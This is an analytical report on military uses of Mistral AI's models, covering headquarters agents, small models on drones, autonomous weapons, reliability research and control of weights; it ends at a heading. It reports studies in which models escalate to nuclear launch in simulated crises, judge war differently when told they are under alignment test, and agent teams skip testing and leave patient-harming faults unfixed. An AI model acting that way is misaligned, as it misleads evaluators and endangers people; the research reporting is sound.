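A command system tracks where units are and shows their positions to everyone who needs them. The agent in the example writes its answer from reports it reads at 22:00, when the sighting of the fuel trucks is 90 minutes old. An agent connected to a command system could request newer positions, but the command system would still do the tracking.

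In France, that system is meant to be Arcadia. A military source quoted by Boursorama compared it to iOS, Apple's phone software, which runs other companies' applications. An agent like the brigade's would be one of those applications. The headquarters could replace the agent without replacing the maps and data it uses, provided the ministry keeps the connections open to other suppliers.

The brigade's agents only write text, unlike a weapon or an autonomous vehicle, which acts on the world directly. No vehicle moves until an officer approves the instructions and the drivers follow them. This limit depends on which tools the developer has connected. The same loop could steer a vehicle if one of its tools controlled the engine and wheels. A buyer who wants only staff support therefore has to check the product's tools and connectors as well as its name.

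### How good is the evidence for use in headquarters?

There is good evidence that the three armed forces have bought or arranged access to software that could help plan operations, but much weaker evidence that any of their headquarters uses agents for this.

The official agreements come first because the buyers helped write or announce them. The uses reported for the French agreement are mostly office tasks such as translation. The partners in Singapore's agreement named mission planning, but as a goal for models they still had to develop. In 2026, Singapore's defence technology agency was still researching how to make agents reliable. Luxembourg's government named no specific task.

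Thierry gives the most direct report of operational use, listing the planning of naval missions among the purposes of the French partnership. He had interviewed a senior AMIAD official, so the claim deserves some weight. But he does not separate routine use from trials in that list, and a planning tool could use one of Mistral's models without using its agents.

Mensch praised the platform to AFP. He is in a position to know how his customers use it, but he also wants to sell it, and he named no headquarters, exercise or result. His comment could equally describe a system in daily use or a successful demonstration.

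His sworn statement that AI is at the heart of operations centres is weaker evidence about Mistral than it may seem, because he was speaking of armies in general. It could be true because of other companies' products, such as the Palantir system that NATO uses. According to the Assemblée nationale record, he also said in the same hearing that armies today use AI reasonably, within the limits of what it can do. That sounds more like cautious use of AI to support staff than using it to direct a battle.

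Army Recognition gives the fullest account of how a brigade might use Mistral's tools. It expects AI to save staffs time by summarising and cross-checking the orders, intelligence notes, maintenance logs and allied documents they have to read. This is plausible and similar to the river example, but the site inferred these uses itself, so its list is not evidence that soldiers use the software this way.

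Journal du Net reports that Large 4 locates objects in satellite and aerial images better than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and expects this to please AMIAD. This ability would be useful for checking a flooded road, but the article does not report that AMIAD has used the model for that purpose.

Mistral's marketing offers little evidence that its agents help a military headquarters. Its page on the French ministry does not mention a headquarters. On its public-sector page, Mistral promises AI for safety and security teams "with people in command of critical decisions", but does not name an army that has it. Mistral would have good commercial reasons to advertise a headquarters that worked well with its agents, but the customer could easily forbid this, so the lack of an example is only weak evidence that none exists.

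## Can Mistral's models run on drones and weapons?

Mistral's smallest models can run on a computer that a drone can carry, but neither Mistral nor its partners have named a drone or weapon in service that uses a Mistral model. In May 2026, AFP mentioned use in weapons only as a possibility. The closest reported case is Pendragon, the French army's experimental robot unit, but the role of Mistral's models there is unclear.

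An AI agent at headquarters writes text that an officer can check, but a model on a drone has to produce output the aircraft can act on within seconds, while running on a small battery and often without a radio link.

Mistral had drones in mind when it released its third generation of models. Euronews (2025) reported that Mistral Large 3 was meant for uses including autonomous drones and small devices without network access. But that model's weights take up 675 gigabytes at one byte each, so the description only makes sense for the small Ministral models released with it.

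### From a camera image to a flight path

Mistral's small vision-language models use a vision encoder to turn the camera picture into lists of numbers. Another layer converts these into the form the language model uses for words, so the model can process the picture together with an instruction such as "follow the road to the bridge". It can answer with a description of what lies ahead or with a waypoint, the next place to fly to.

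In July 2026 Mistral unveiled a model that chooses waypoints for robots. It has about eight billion weights, and its only sensor is an ordinary camera. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Robostral Navigate*, the model marks where the robot should go next in the current image and gives the direction it should face on arrival. If the destination is outside the image, the model gives a movement instead, such as two metres forward and 1.5 metres to the left. Mistral says the model works on wheeled, legged and flying robots.

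Other software has to turn the marked spot into a direction. Suppose the image is 640 pixels wide and the camera sees 90 degrees from side to side, which gives it a focal length of 320 pixels. If the model marks a spot 160 pixels to the right of centre, the drone has to turn right by:

arctan(160 / 320) ≈ 27 degrees

Software can estimate the distance to an object in a single picture if the object's size is known. A lorry 2.5 metres wide that spans 20 pixels is about 320 × 2.5 / 20 = 40 metres away.

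A conventional flight controller then flies the drone, reading the motion sensors hundreds of times a second and adjusting the motors to keep it stable and on course. The model only has to supply a new waypoint every second or so. The developer can also give the controller fixed rules, such as a minimum height, that apply whatever waypoint the model supplies.

Mistral tested its model on R2R-CE, a benchmark in which a simulated robot follows written directions through buildings. The model succeeded 76.6 percent of the time in buildings it had not trained on, 4.5 points better than the best system with depth sensors or several cameras. The Decoder's *Mistral enters robotics with Robostral Navigate* gives a success rate of up to 79.4 percent, but that is the score for buildings the model had trained on.

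A failure rate of nearly one in four would be far too high for a military drone, and a battlefield is harder to navigate than a corridor. Mistral trained the model entirely in simulation, on about 400,000 routes through 6,000 virtual scenes. The company lists manufacturing, delivery, logistics and hospitality as uses, and Reuters' *Mistral launches first robotics model in physical AI push* also describes a move into factories and warehouses. Still, the model is good evidence that Mistral has skills relevant to its drone navigation research with Singapore's defence technology agency.

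### How Mistral shrinks a model

Mistral made its Ministral 3 models by cutting down a larger one, Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion weights. *Ministral 3* (2026) sets out the method:

1. The engineers removed the parts that seemed to matter least, such as layers whose output was weak compared with their input, until about 14 billion weights remained.
2. They trained the reduced model to imitate the original, which is called distillation.
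3. They cut the result to eight billion weights and trained it again, then repeated both steps to reach three billion.

In ordinary training, a model learns from the one word that actually came next in a text. In distillation, the small model learns from the probabilities that the large model gives to every possible next word. Suppose that after "The road is" the large model gives "flooded" 60 percent, "blocked" 30 percent and "clear" 10 percent, while the small one gives them 40, 40 and 20 percent. Training reduces the mismatch between the two, which is:

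0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.09

The mismatch is zero when the probabilities are identical. The small model therefore learns that "blocked" was a reasonable alternative, even if the text only contained "flooded".

According to the Assemblée nationale record, Mensch told deputies that Mistral uses distillation on a massive scale to offer customers cheaper models. He added that the company still has to train large models itself so that it knows what is in them and can control them.

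The smallest model performs much worse than the original. It scores 59.2 percent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 79.3 percent for the original. On MathVista, a test of mathematical problems presented in pictures, the score falls from 51.3 to 23.3 percent. Both models use the same vision encoder, so the smallest one probably receives much the same information from a picture but reasons about it less well. On a drone, weaker reasoning about images would matter more than the loss of general knowledge.

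Mistral's engineers also found that their first three-billion-parameter reasoning model repeated itself and sometimes never finished an answer. Further distillation helped, but a drone would still need software that stops the model after a fixed time and switches to a safe action, such as hovering. Singapore's DSO, which wants small reasoning models for machines in the field, will face the same problem.

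### Does it fit on a drone?

Developers can shrink a model further by storing its weights less precisely, which is called quantisation. A weight normally takes up 16 bits. Cutting that to four bits leaves only 16 possible values, so the software stores a group of weights as small whole numbers with a shared step size. If the step is 0.1, the software stores a weight of 0.234 as 2 and later reads it back as 0.2. Together, these rounding errors can change the model's answers, so the developer has to test the compressed version on the drone's task.

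The memory needed for the weights is their number multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. The smallest Ministral 3 model has 3.4 billion weights in its language model and 0.4 billion in its vision encoder, according to FriendliAI, a company that hosts models. At two bytes each, that is:

3.8 billion × 2 bytes = 7.6 gigabytes

| Bytes per weight | Smallest Ministral 3 (3.8 billion weights) | Robostral Navigate (about 8 billion weights) |
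|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 GB | 16 GB |
| 1 | 3.8 GB | 8 GB |
| 0.5 | 1.9 GB | 4 GB |

In practice, the model needs somewhat more memory. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026), a biology study that used the smallest model, reports that it loads in under 3 gigabytes at four bits. The extra memory is probably needed because software often leaves some parts of the model at higher precision. For example, if 0.4 billion of the weights stay at two bytes each, the total is 2.5 gigabytes.

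The model also needs working memory for the pictures and text it is processing. Based on the published design, this is about 0.1 megabytes per token, or 0.4 gigabytes for 4,000 tokens. The model's full limit of 256,000 tokens would take about 27 gigabytes, so a drone's software would have to discard most of the earlier pictures.

The Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer that hobbyists can buy, has up to 8 gigabytes of memory. The four-bit model would fit and leave room for the drone's other software.

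### Power, delay and lost radio links

That computer uses up to 25 watts. A drone that hovers on 200 watts with a 100 watt-hour battery can stay up for 30 minutes. Another 25 watts would cut this to under 27 minutes, and the weight of the computer and its cooling would cut it further.

Delay is a bigger problem. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a strike demonstration in which the Swedish company Scaleout Systems ran the object detector YOLOv8 Nano on this computer. The detector has only about three million weights, but it took about 30 milliseconds per image. In that time, a drone flying at 20 metres per second moves 0.6 metres.

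A language model has to read nearly all its weights from memory for every token it writes. The computer can read about 100 gigabytes a second at best, so reading 1.7 gigabytes of weights takes 17 milliseconds. Writing a 20-token answer would take a third of a second, during which the drone would travel nearly 7 metres, and processing the picture would add to the delay. The drone could use the model to choose between two roads, but the model would be too slow to help it dodge a cable.

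The main military reason to accept these limits is that jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot and from satellite navigation. A model on board could still follow landmarks. In another Scaleout test, engineers cut the connection to a laboratory computer. The computer kept analysing images at full speed and sent its records once the connection returned. However, the operator cannot see or correct what the machine is doing while the connection is down.

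Weapons can already act alone without a language model. In a demonstration with a BAE Systems Bofors munition, Scaleout's small vision models found and ranked targets. The drone flew to an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive on it, without needing a radio link. Mistral's models would be more useful for interpreting an operator's orders or describing what the drone has found than for guiding the final attack.

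### What are Helsing and Airbus doing with the models?

Drone and aircraft makers could put Mistral's models into their equipment, and Mistral has agreements with two large ones. Because the Ministral 3 models are Apache-licensed, a smaller manufacturer could use them without an agreement, and possibly without Mistral knowing.

The Mistral partnership that Helsing (2025) announced on 10 February 2025 is the closest to weapons, because Helsing makes strike drones used in Ukraine. The two companies are developing vision-language-action models, which produce actions, such as a command to turn, as well as text. They want military machines to understand their surroundings, talk naturally with operators and support faster decisions. They named no product, price or delivery date.

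Four days later, Ukraine's industry ministry announced wider cooperation with Helsing. Helsing's co-founder Gundbert Scherf said the company had delivered on a commitment to make jamming-resistant strike drones for Ukraine (Rozouvan, 2025, *Ukraine and Helsing expand AI co-operation development*). Those drones are very unlikely to have used anything from Helsing's partnership with Mistral, which was less than a week old.

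In November 2025 Mistral AI wrote that it was "accelerating the development" of the models with Helsing. Mistral AI's *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026), published that April, mostly repeats the original aims. The partners have announced nothing in service after fourteen months, but that is not long for a weapons project, and they may be keeping a trial secret.

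The Airbus agreement of May 2026 is broader and mostly concerns ordinary engineering. It gives Airbus access to Mistral's researchers and some influence over its future products. Airbus is "exploring" whether to run models on board aircraft and spacecraft, for example to recognise objects and improve flight safety. The defence uses it gives as examples are coding and cyber investigations, neither of which involves a weapon.

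In June, Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* reported that the first applications would be documentation and pilot assistance, not weapons. In July, CNA's *Airbus picks Iliad's Scaleway for AI, defence work in sovereignty push* reported that Airbus also planned to use Mistral's technology for military applications and certified aviation systems. Certification means convincing a regulator that a system behaves safely, which is hard for a model that can answer the same question in different ways. The extension that La Lettre reported in November is for cybersecurity and does not bring the models closer to use on aircraft. Airbus has not announced any aircraft or weapon that carries a Mistral model.

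Mistral's models may run on satellites first. The company is working with Loft Orbital on Altair, a planned constellation of 50 satellites that will analyse pictures on board with Nvidia chips and could report a suspicious ship within seconds. According to Lautier's *Mistral, seule IA européenne dans l'espace*, the first intended customers are states, including France. The first satellite was due to launch in October 2026. Satellites have solar power and don't have to steer around obstacles, so success there would be weak evidence that the models can run on drones.

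### Does deterrence require autonomous weapons?

Mensch told French deputies in May that deploying AI, "in autonomous systems in particular", was indispensable to conventional deterrence, which means using non-nuclear forces to discourage an attack. He cited Russia's use of AI in drones and the need for AI countermeasures, and said France therefore had to master the technology from end to end.

The argument is strongest for defence against drones. In November 2026 the French forces received their first French-made interceptor drones, the Gobi Zephyr. It weighs 2.5 kilograms and destroys other drones by ramming them at up to 350 kilometres an hour. A person authorises the mission and the drone then chases the target itself, according to Clubic's *La France reçoit ses premiers drones chasseurs de drones*. A human pilot would struggle to chase many drones at once.

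Harmattan AI, another French company, makes the Gobi Zephyr interceptor. At top speed, it would travel 33 metres in the time a small Mistral model takes to write a 20-token answer. France may well need AI in its interceptors, but not a language model.

Humanitarian critics object to letting a machine decide whom to attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot predict. A UN expert group has also concluded, according to Tom's Hardware, that complying with the laws of war requires human judgment and control. An autonomous weapon may correctly identify a soldier but fail to detect that he is surrendering, or find the right vehicle but not the family sheltering behind it. Jamming makes this objection harder to answer, because autonomy is most useful when the operator has lost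 contact with the drone and cannot call off the attack.

Defenders of autonomy can reply that a person still decides before launch, as with the Gobi Zephyr. I find this convincing for an interceptor that rams other drones, since its target is a machine and it carries no explosive. It is much less convincing for a strike drone like the one in the Swedish demonstration, which ranked possible targets itself, although people set the limits of the mission and could intervene. A person who approves a type of target in advance hasn't judged the particular vehicle the drone finds. Mensch's premise about countermeasures supports the interceptor, but his conclusion about autonomous systems also covers the strike drone.

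Mensch also told the deputies that Mistral's systems keep people in the loop for important decisions, but he admitted that this is difficult. He said people tend to be a little lazy and think less as the machine does more for them. About ten designers at Mistral work on how people interact with its systems. Better interfaces may help a staff officer stay alert, but they cannot help an operator who has lost the connection to a drone.

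Mistral's open models also weaken the deterrence argument in one respect, because Russian engineers can download the same Ministral weights. France would have to get its advantage from its own data, its drones and how quickly it improves them. At the front, the other side counters a new technique after six weeks on average, according to Clubic, which cites a French Senate report.

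## How reliable are such systems in military decisions?

No independent test of Mistral's systems in the armed forces of France, Singapore or Luxembourg appears to be public. Singapore's DSO has not published the threshold that its model reportedly met, and DSTA has announced no results from its research on evaluating AI agents.

The closest evidence comes from US Air Force trials, simulated crises and experiments on how people use automated advice. In the Air Force trials, AI drafted plans far faster than officers did, and in one trial the best tool's plans were also better. But a language model may change its advice when someone rewords the question or asks it again, and people do not always notice when the advice is wrong.

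### Can AI plan faster and better than officers?

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams built planning tools in a couple of weeks, and military staff tried them in Las Vegas on invented problems.

The second experiment, in the summer, involved choosing an aircraft and a weapon for a given target. Crews working alone competed against crews with AI tools. A Space Force general involved in the trial, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, said the software proposed ten plans in about eight seconds, while the crews took 16 minutes to propose three. But some of the software's plans would not have worked. As an example, the general described a tool choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

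The US Department of War reported that the software was about as accurate as the crews. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and the department predicted that a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90 percent. It also reported that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, far more than any staff could read. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* puts the AI's output at 30 times that of the human teams. This does not match the general's figures of ten against three, so the officials were probably counting different things.

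The third experiment, in September, was closer to the work of a headquarters. American, Canadian and British staff drafted whole courses of action, such as how to move aircraft after damage to their base. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, people took about 19 minutes and 48 percent of their plans were viable. The AI tools were up to 90 percent faster, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable.

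*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of AI planning, but the conditions helped the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the project, said the organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of background documents beforehand, which the people often forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and text so that its software could read them. In a real headquarters, someone would have to do that again whenever the data changed.

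The 97 percent is also the score of the best of seven teams, and the Air Force has not published the others' scores. Selecting the best score afterwards overstates how well the tools perform. If seven equally good tools each wrote 20 plans, and 80 percent of such plans were viable in the long run, the highest score would average about 91 percent. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 97 to 48, but a buyer should expect less than 97 percent from a typical tool.

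Even if 97 percent of plans are good, a set of ten will contain at least one bad plan about a quarter of the time, assuming errors are independent. An officer who spent two minutes checking each plan would need 20 minutes, about as long as the staff took to write their own. The time saved therefore depends on how quickly people can check a plan, which the published results do not cover.

Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. His team saw no invented facts in the third experiment, but he warned that language models may make mistakes with military jargon and acronyms absent from their training data. That risk is a reason to fine-tune Mistral's models on defence data, as France plans to do.

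The Air Force did not name the companies, so it is unknown whether any of the tools used a Mistral model. The results show what well-prepared software can do with clean data, but they are weaker evidence of how reliably an assistant would search a ministry's own files.

### What Mistral's models did in simulated crises

Researchers have placed Mistral's models in imaginary wars. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models, including Mistral Large 3, the company's previous flagship.

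Each model advised Alpha, an invented country, in the last round of a contest with its rival Beta. The model chose a level of pressure from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch). Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and a launch destroyed Beta and won the game at once, with no possibility of retaliation. Touchent tested each model with Alpha losing, level and winning, and with instructions in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model made 360 decisions, 30 for each combination.

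Mistral Large 3 launched in 357 of the runs. When Alpha was already winning and did not need the weapon, the model still launched in 119 runs out of 120. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a launch for five of the nine models, in English and French.

| Model | Losing, English | Losing, French | Level, English | Level, French | Winning, English | Winning, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
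| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 100 | 93 | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mistral Large 3 did what its instructions rewarded, since Touchent deliberately made launching the best move. He also told the models that their leaders expected to win and left out any mention of civilians. He presented the task as an academic game because several models refused to answer when he asked about a nuclear strike directly. The result therefore does not mean that Mistral's model would recommend a nuclear strike to a French general.

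The rules alone cannot explain the result, however, because Claude Opus 4.6 had the same instructions and never launched when Alpha was winning. Some models hold back without being told to, but Mistral Large 3 almost never did. Mensch told French deputies that Mistral's approach is to follow instructions with as little bias as possible, according to the Assemblée nationale record. He was talking about politically loaded questions, but the same approach would suit an army that wants to set the limits itself. That army would then have to write every limit into the instructions, because the model may not add one that the staff forgot.

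The language a model is tested in matters to all three customers. Switching from English to French lowered Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40 percent to zero when Alpha was winning, and raised Gemini Pro's from 53 percent to 100. The rate for Mistral's model barely changed, but it was so close to 100 percent that the test could hardly have detected a difference. Singapore and Luxembourg both work in several languages, so they would be unwise to test a model in only one.

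### Models answer differently when they know it is a test

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, again including Mistral Large 3, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. He described each war by five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, each set to "low" or "high", which gave 32 possible wars. Every model judged each war ten times, then ten more times with a sentence added at the start to tell it that this was a test of its alignment with human values.

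The added sentence lowered the models' average willingness to go to war from 20.7 to 7.3, with every model dropping by between 5 and 27 points. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models before the sentence was added, but civilian victims had the most influence on 12 afterward, mainly because the chance of success carried less weight.

The finding affects how France's AMIAD and Singapore's DSTA should test what they buy, although the sentence was blunter than anything a careful tester would write and a score out of 100 is a poor imitation of staff work. If the model can tell that it is being tested, a good score may not predict the quality of its advice in routine work, so the safest test would look exactly like that work.

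### The same question can get a different answer

An army also needs to know whether a model would give the same advice twice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, none of them from Mistral, on 151 scenarios written by experts. They changed the countries involved and added sentences about the stakes to turn the scenarios into 9,514 questions, then asked each model every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

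On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. The researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that makes the model's word choice partly random, and both could have contributed to the inconsistency. An army that runs the model on its own servers can reduce this randomness. That would make the answers more consistent but not more correct, and it could hide how close the model had been to recommending something else.

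The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons also varied by model, from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese. An army that replaces one model with another may therefore get different advice from an otherwise identical system, and should repeat its tests after every update.

Time pressure can change a model's behaviour too. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used tactical nuclear weapons and lost every time. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three quarters of them. None of the three models ever made even a minimal concession, although the game offered eight ways to do so.

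The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the scenario. His sample was also small, at 21 games, and he did not test a Mistral model. But military headquarters usually work to deadlines, so a buyer who tests a model only on problems without a time limit could miss a change like the one in GPT-5.2.

### Earlier studies of escalation

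An older Mistral model, Mixtral 8x22B, did comparatively well in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), which compared seven models on 400 scenarios. Models from Alibaba and Google and the smallest Meta model tested recommended escalation significantly more often than Mixtral and the others. Nearly all the models' makers have since replaced them. Mistral Large 3's near-constant launches in Touchent's test are probably due more to differences between the two tests than to a change at Mistral, since Touchent made escalation the winning move and the earlier researchers did not.

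Much of this research goes back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). They had language models run invented countries and found that most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases with nuclear weapons. Even in neutral scenarios, only GPT-4 did much to reduce tensions. One explanation they suggested but did not test was that the models had learned from international relations scholarship, which covers how conflicts escalate more than how they end.

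All these simulations concern decisions that a head of government would make. In the reported uses of Mistral's models, no one asks the software whether to start a war, so the simulations are poor predictors of what the models would recommend there. The findings about wording, language, deadlines and repeated questions are more likely to apply, because they are not specific to nuclear weapons.

### Do soldiers trust automated advice too much?

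A person who checks every recommendation can catch many of these errors, but people tend to rely too much on automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias. They may follow a wrong recommendation or fail to act because the system raised no alarm.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

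In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, and the public 9 percent. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, which would make distrust a bigger problem than over-trust. That figure is probably too high. They write that they counted only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but their 516 rounds for the cadets are almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which cadets received any AI advice:

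236 cadets × 5 easy rounds × 4/9 with AI advice ≈ 524

The 45 percent therefore seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Distrust does occur, though. The War Zone describes an earlier American test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him.

The cadets' low rate of over-trust is encouraging for armies, but they were students looking at pictures, not tired officers on duty. They had also got 77 percent correct in the practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the public, and an officer reading an AI's summary of 200 documents cannot spot its errors as easily. The experiment did not test whether people fail to act when a system gives no warning, which is the more likely danger when an agent's search misses a report.

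Better software may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software can still be safer overall. If a tool is right 70 percent of the time and its users catch nine errors in ten, 3 percent of its recommendations are errors that slip through. A tool that is right 97 percent of the time lets through the same 3 percent even if nobody checks anything. But the remaining errors may be serious, since one of them could be a school on a list of military targets.

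### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* puts the number of children killed at 123, and a UN mission counted 157 deaths in all. US Central Command was using Palantir's Maven system to prepare targets. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that Maven included Anthropic's model Claude. Nothing suggests that Mistral was involved.

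The site of the Minab school had once been part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as military. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven let staff do in minutes some work that used to take hours.

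Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths. No member of those teams had reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said Palantir had since added a function to Maven that looks for such flaws.

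Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans make the final decision on what to strike. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed this was also true of the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October 2026, so the case against the software rests on anonymous accounts. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, whatever part AI played, but the White House dismissed the mission's report.

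If the officials are right, this was a kind of over-trust that the West Point experiment did not test. The staff assumed the target was valid because they saw no warning, while the supplier did not think it was responsible for such warnings. The French, Singaporean and Luxembourg forces could reduce that risk by agreeing with Mistral in writing who checks whether a document is out of date.

### Do agents in a team check one another?

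Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that a second agent, which an army might add as a check, often fails to catch the mistakes of the first. They gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine agents, one managing eight programmers, and ran most versions of the experiment about 30 times.

One job was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, even perfect software would have to treat 27 of them:

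(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents could not meet both targets, so they had to choose between safety and money. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 16 more patients out of 28. Two weaker models had gaps of only one and five points. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

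The researchers attributed much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software. When they found that it harmed patients, they were less likely to fix it if the fault lay outside their own part. These behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis job but explained the news results less clearly.

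Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with the power to change any agent's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and included no military tasks, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about Mistral's agents. But the same weakness could easily appear in a military headquarters. In the river-crossing example, one agent could report stranded fuel trucks while another listed the same battalion as refuelled, and the officer might never learn of the contradiction unless a third agent had the job of comparing the two reports.

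### Does the evidence support Mistral's remedies?

Mensch admitted under oath that people think less as the machine does more, and described three safeguards to the deputies. Mistral's ten or so interface designers try to keep people who rely on summaries sufficiently informed. The company advises the army on how reliable its tools are, which Mensch called a duty. It also gives customers tools to monitor their applications and check that they work as intended.

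Research offers some support for the designers' work, depending on what they build. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Prompting an officer to open two sources before approving a plan would fit this advice better than adding a paragraph of reasoning. Mensch said people need stimulation to stay involved, which is close to the review's conclusion, but he gave the committee no test results for Mistral's designs.

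Advice about a tool's reliability can work if it reaches the person using the tool. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when they heard that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing, but in only 4.6 percent when they heard that testing was still under way. Members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. This suggests that trained officers adjust their trust to what they know about a tool. But Mensch described advising the army at the start of a project, and a warning given to the ministry then may not reach a lieutenant using the tool two years later. Mistral also sells the product it is assessing, so the army needs its own test results.

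The case for monitoring tools is the least developed. Such tools help only if someone reads the agent's logs, and the experiments described here did not test whether the tools make staff more careful. The work on agent teams suggests that extra checking helps most when someone has both the responsibility and the power to act on the results.

Mensch also told AFP that Mistral builds guardrails into its AI to "stop it from taking unreasonable actions", and always deploys it where someone can unplug it. Those measures could stop an agent that sends orders without permission, but they would not catch a plausible plan that contains a factual error, because the software would be working normally and no one would see a reason to unplug it.

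## Who controls the systems once they are delivered?

An army that keeps a model's weights on its own closed network controls that copy almost completely. Mistral cannot switch it off or see what soldiers ask the model. But the army still needs Mistral for newer models, and it needs American chips to run them. The armies decide how to use the software, and outsiders can rarely check how they apply the rules that govern its use.

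### What does a state gain by holding the weights?

A supplier that hosts a model can cut off access at any time, and a government with power over the supplier can force it to do so. Neither can cut off a model that runs on the army's own server.

Running the model there also keeps the data out of reach of foreign courts, because the supplier never receives it and so cannot hand it over. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's director of public affairs, told the French committee of inquiry that a cloud provider does not become sovereign by opening a local subsidiary, according to the Assemblée nationale record. She wanted buyers to ensure that no foreign company controls the provider and that American law never applies to the stored data. She cited as an example the Cloud Act, which lets US authorities order American providers to hand over data even if it is stored abroad.

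Having the files does not guarantee that a buyer can keep using the software. Commercial software can include a licence key that expires, so a careful buyer would disconnect a test server, set its clock past the end of the contract and see what still works. The legal right to use a commercial product may also end with the contract, even if the software keeps running. Mistral's Apache-licensed models can still be used legally after the contract ends.

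### The June 2026 access cut

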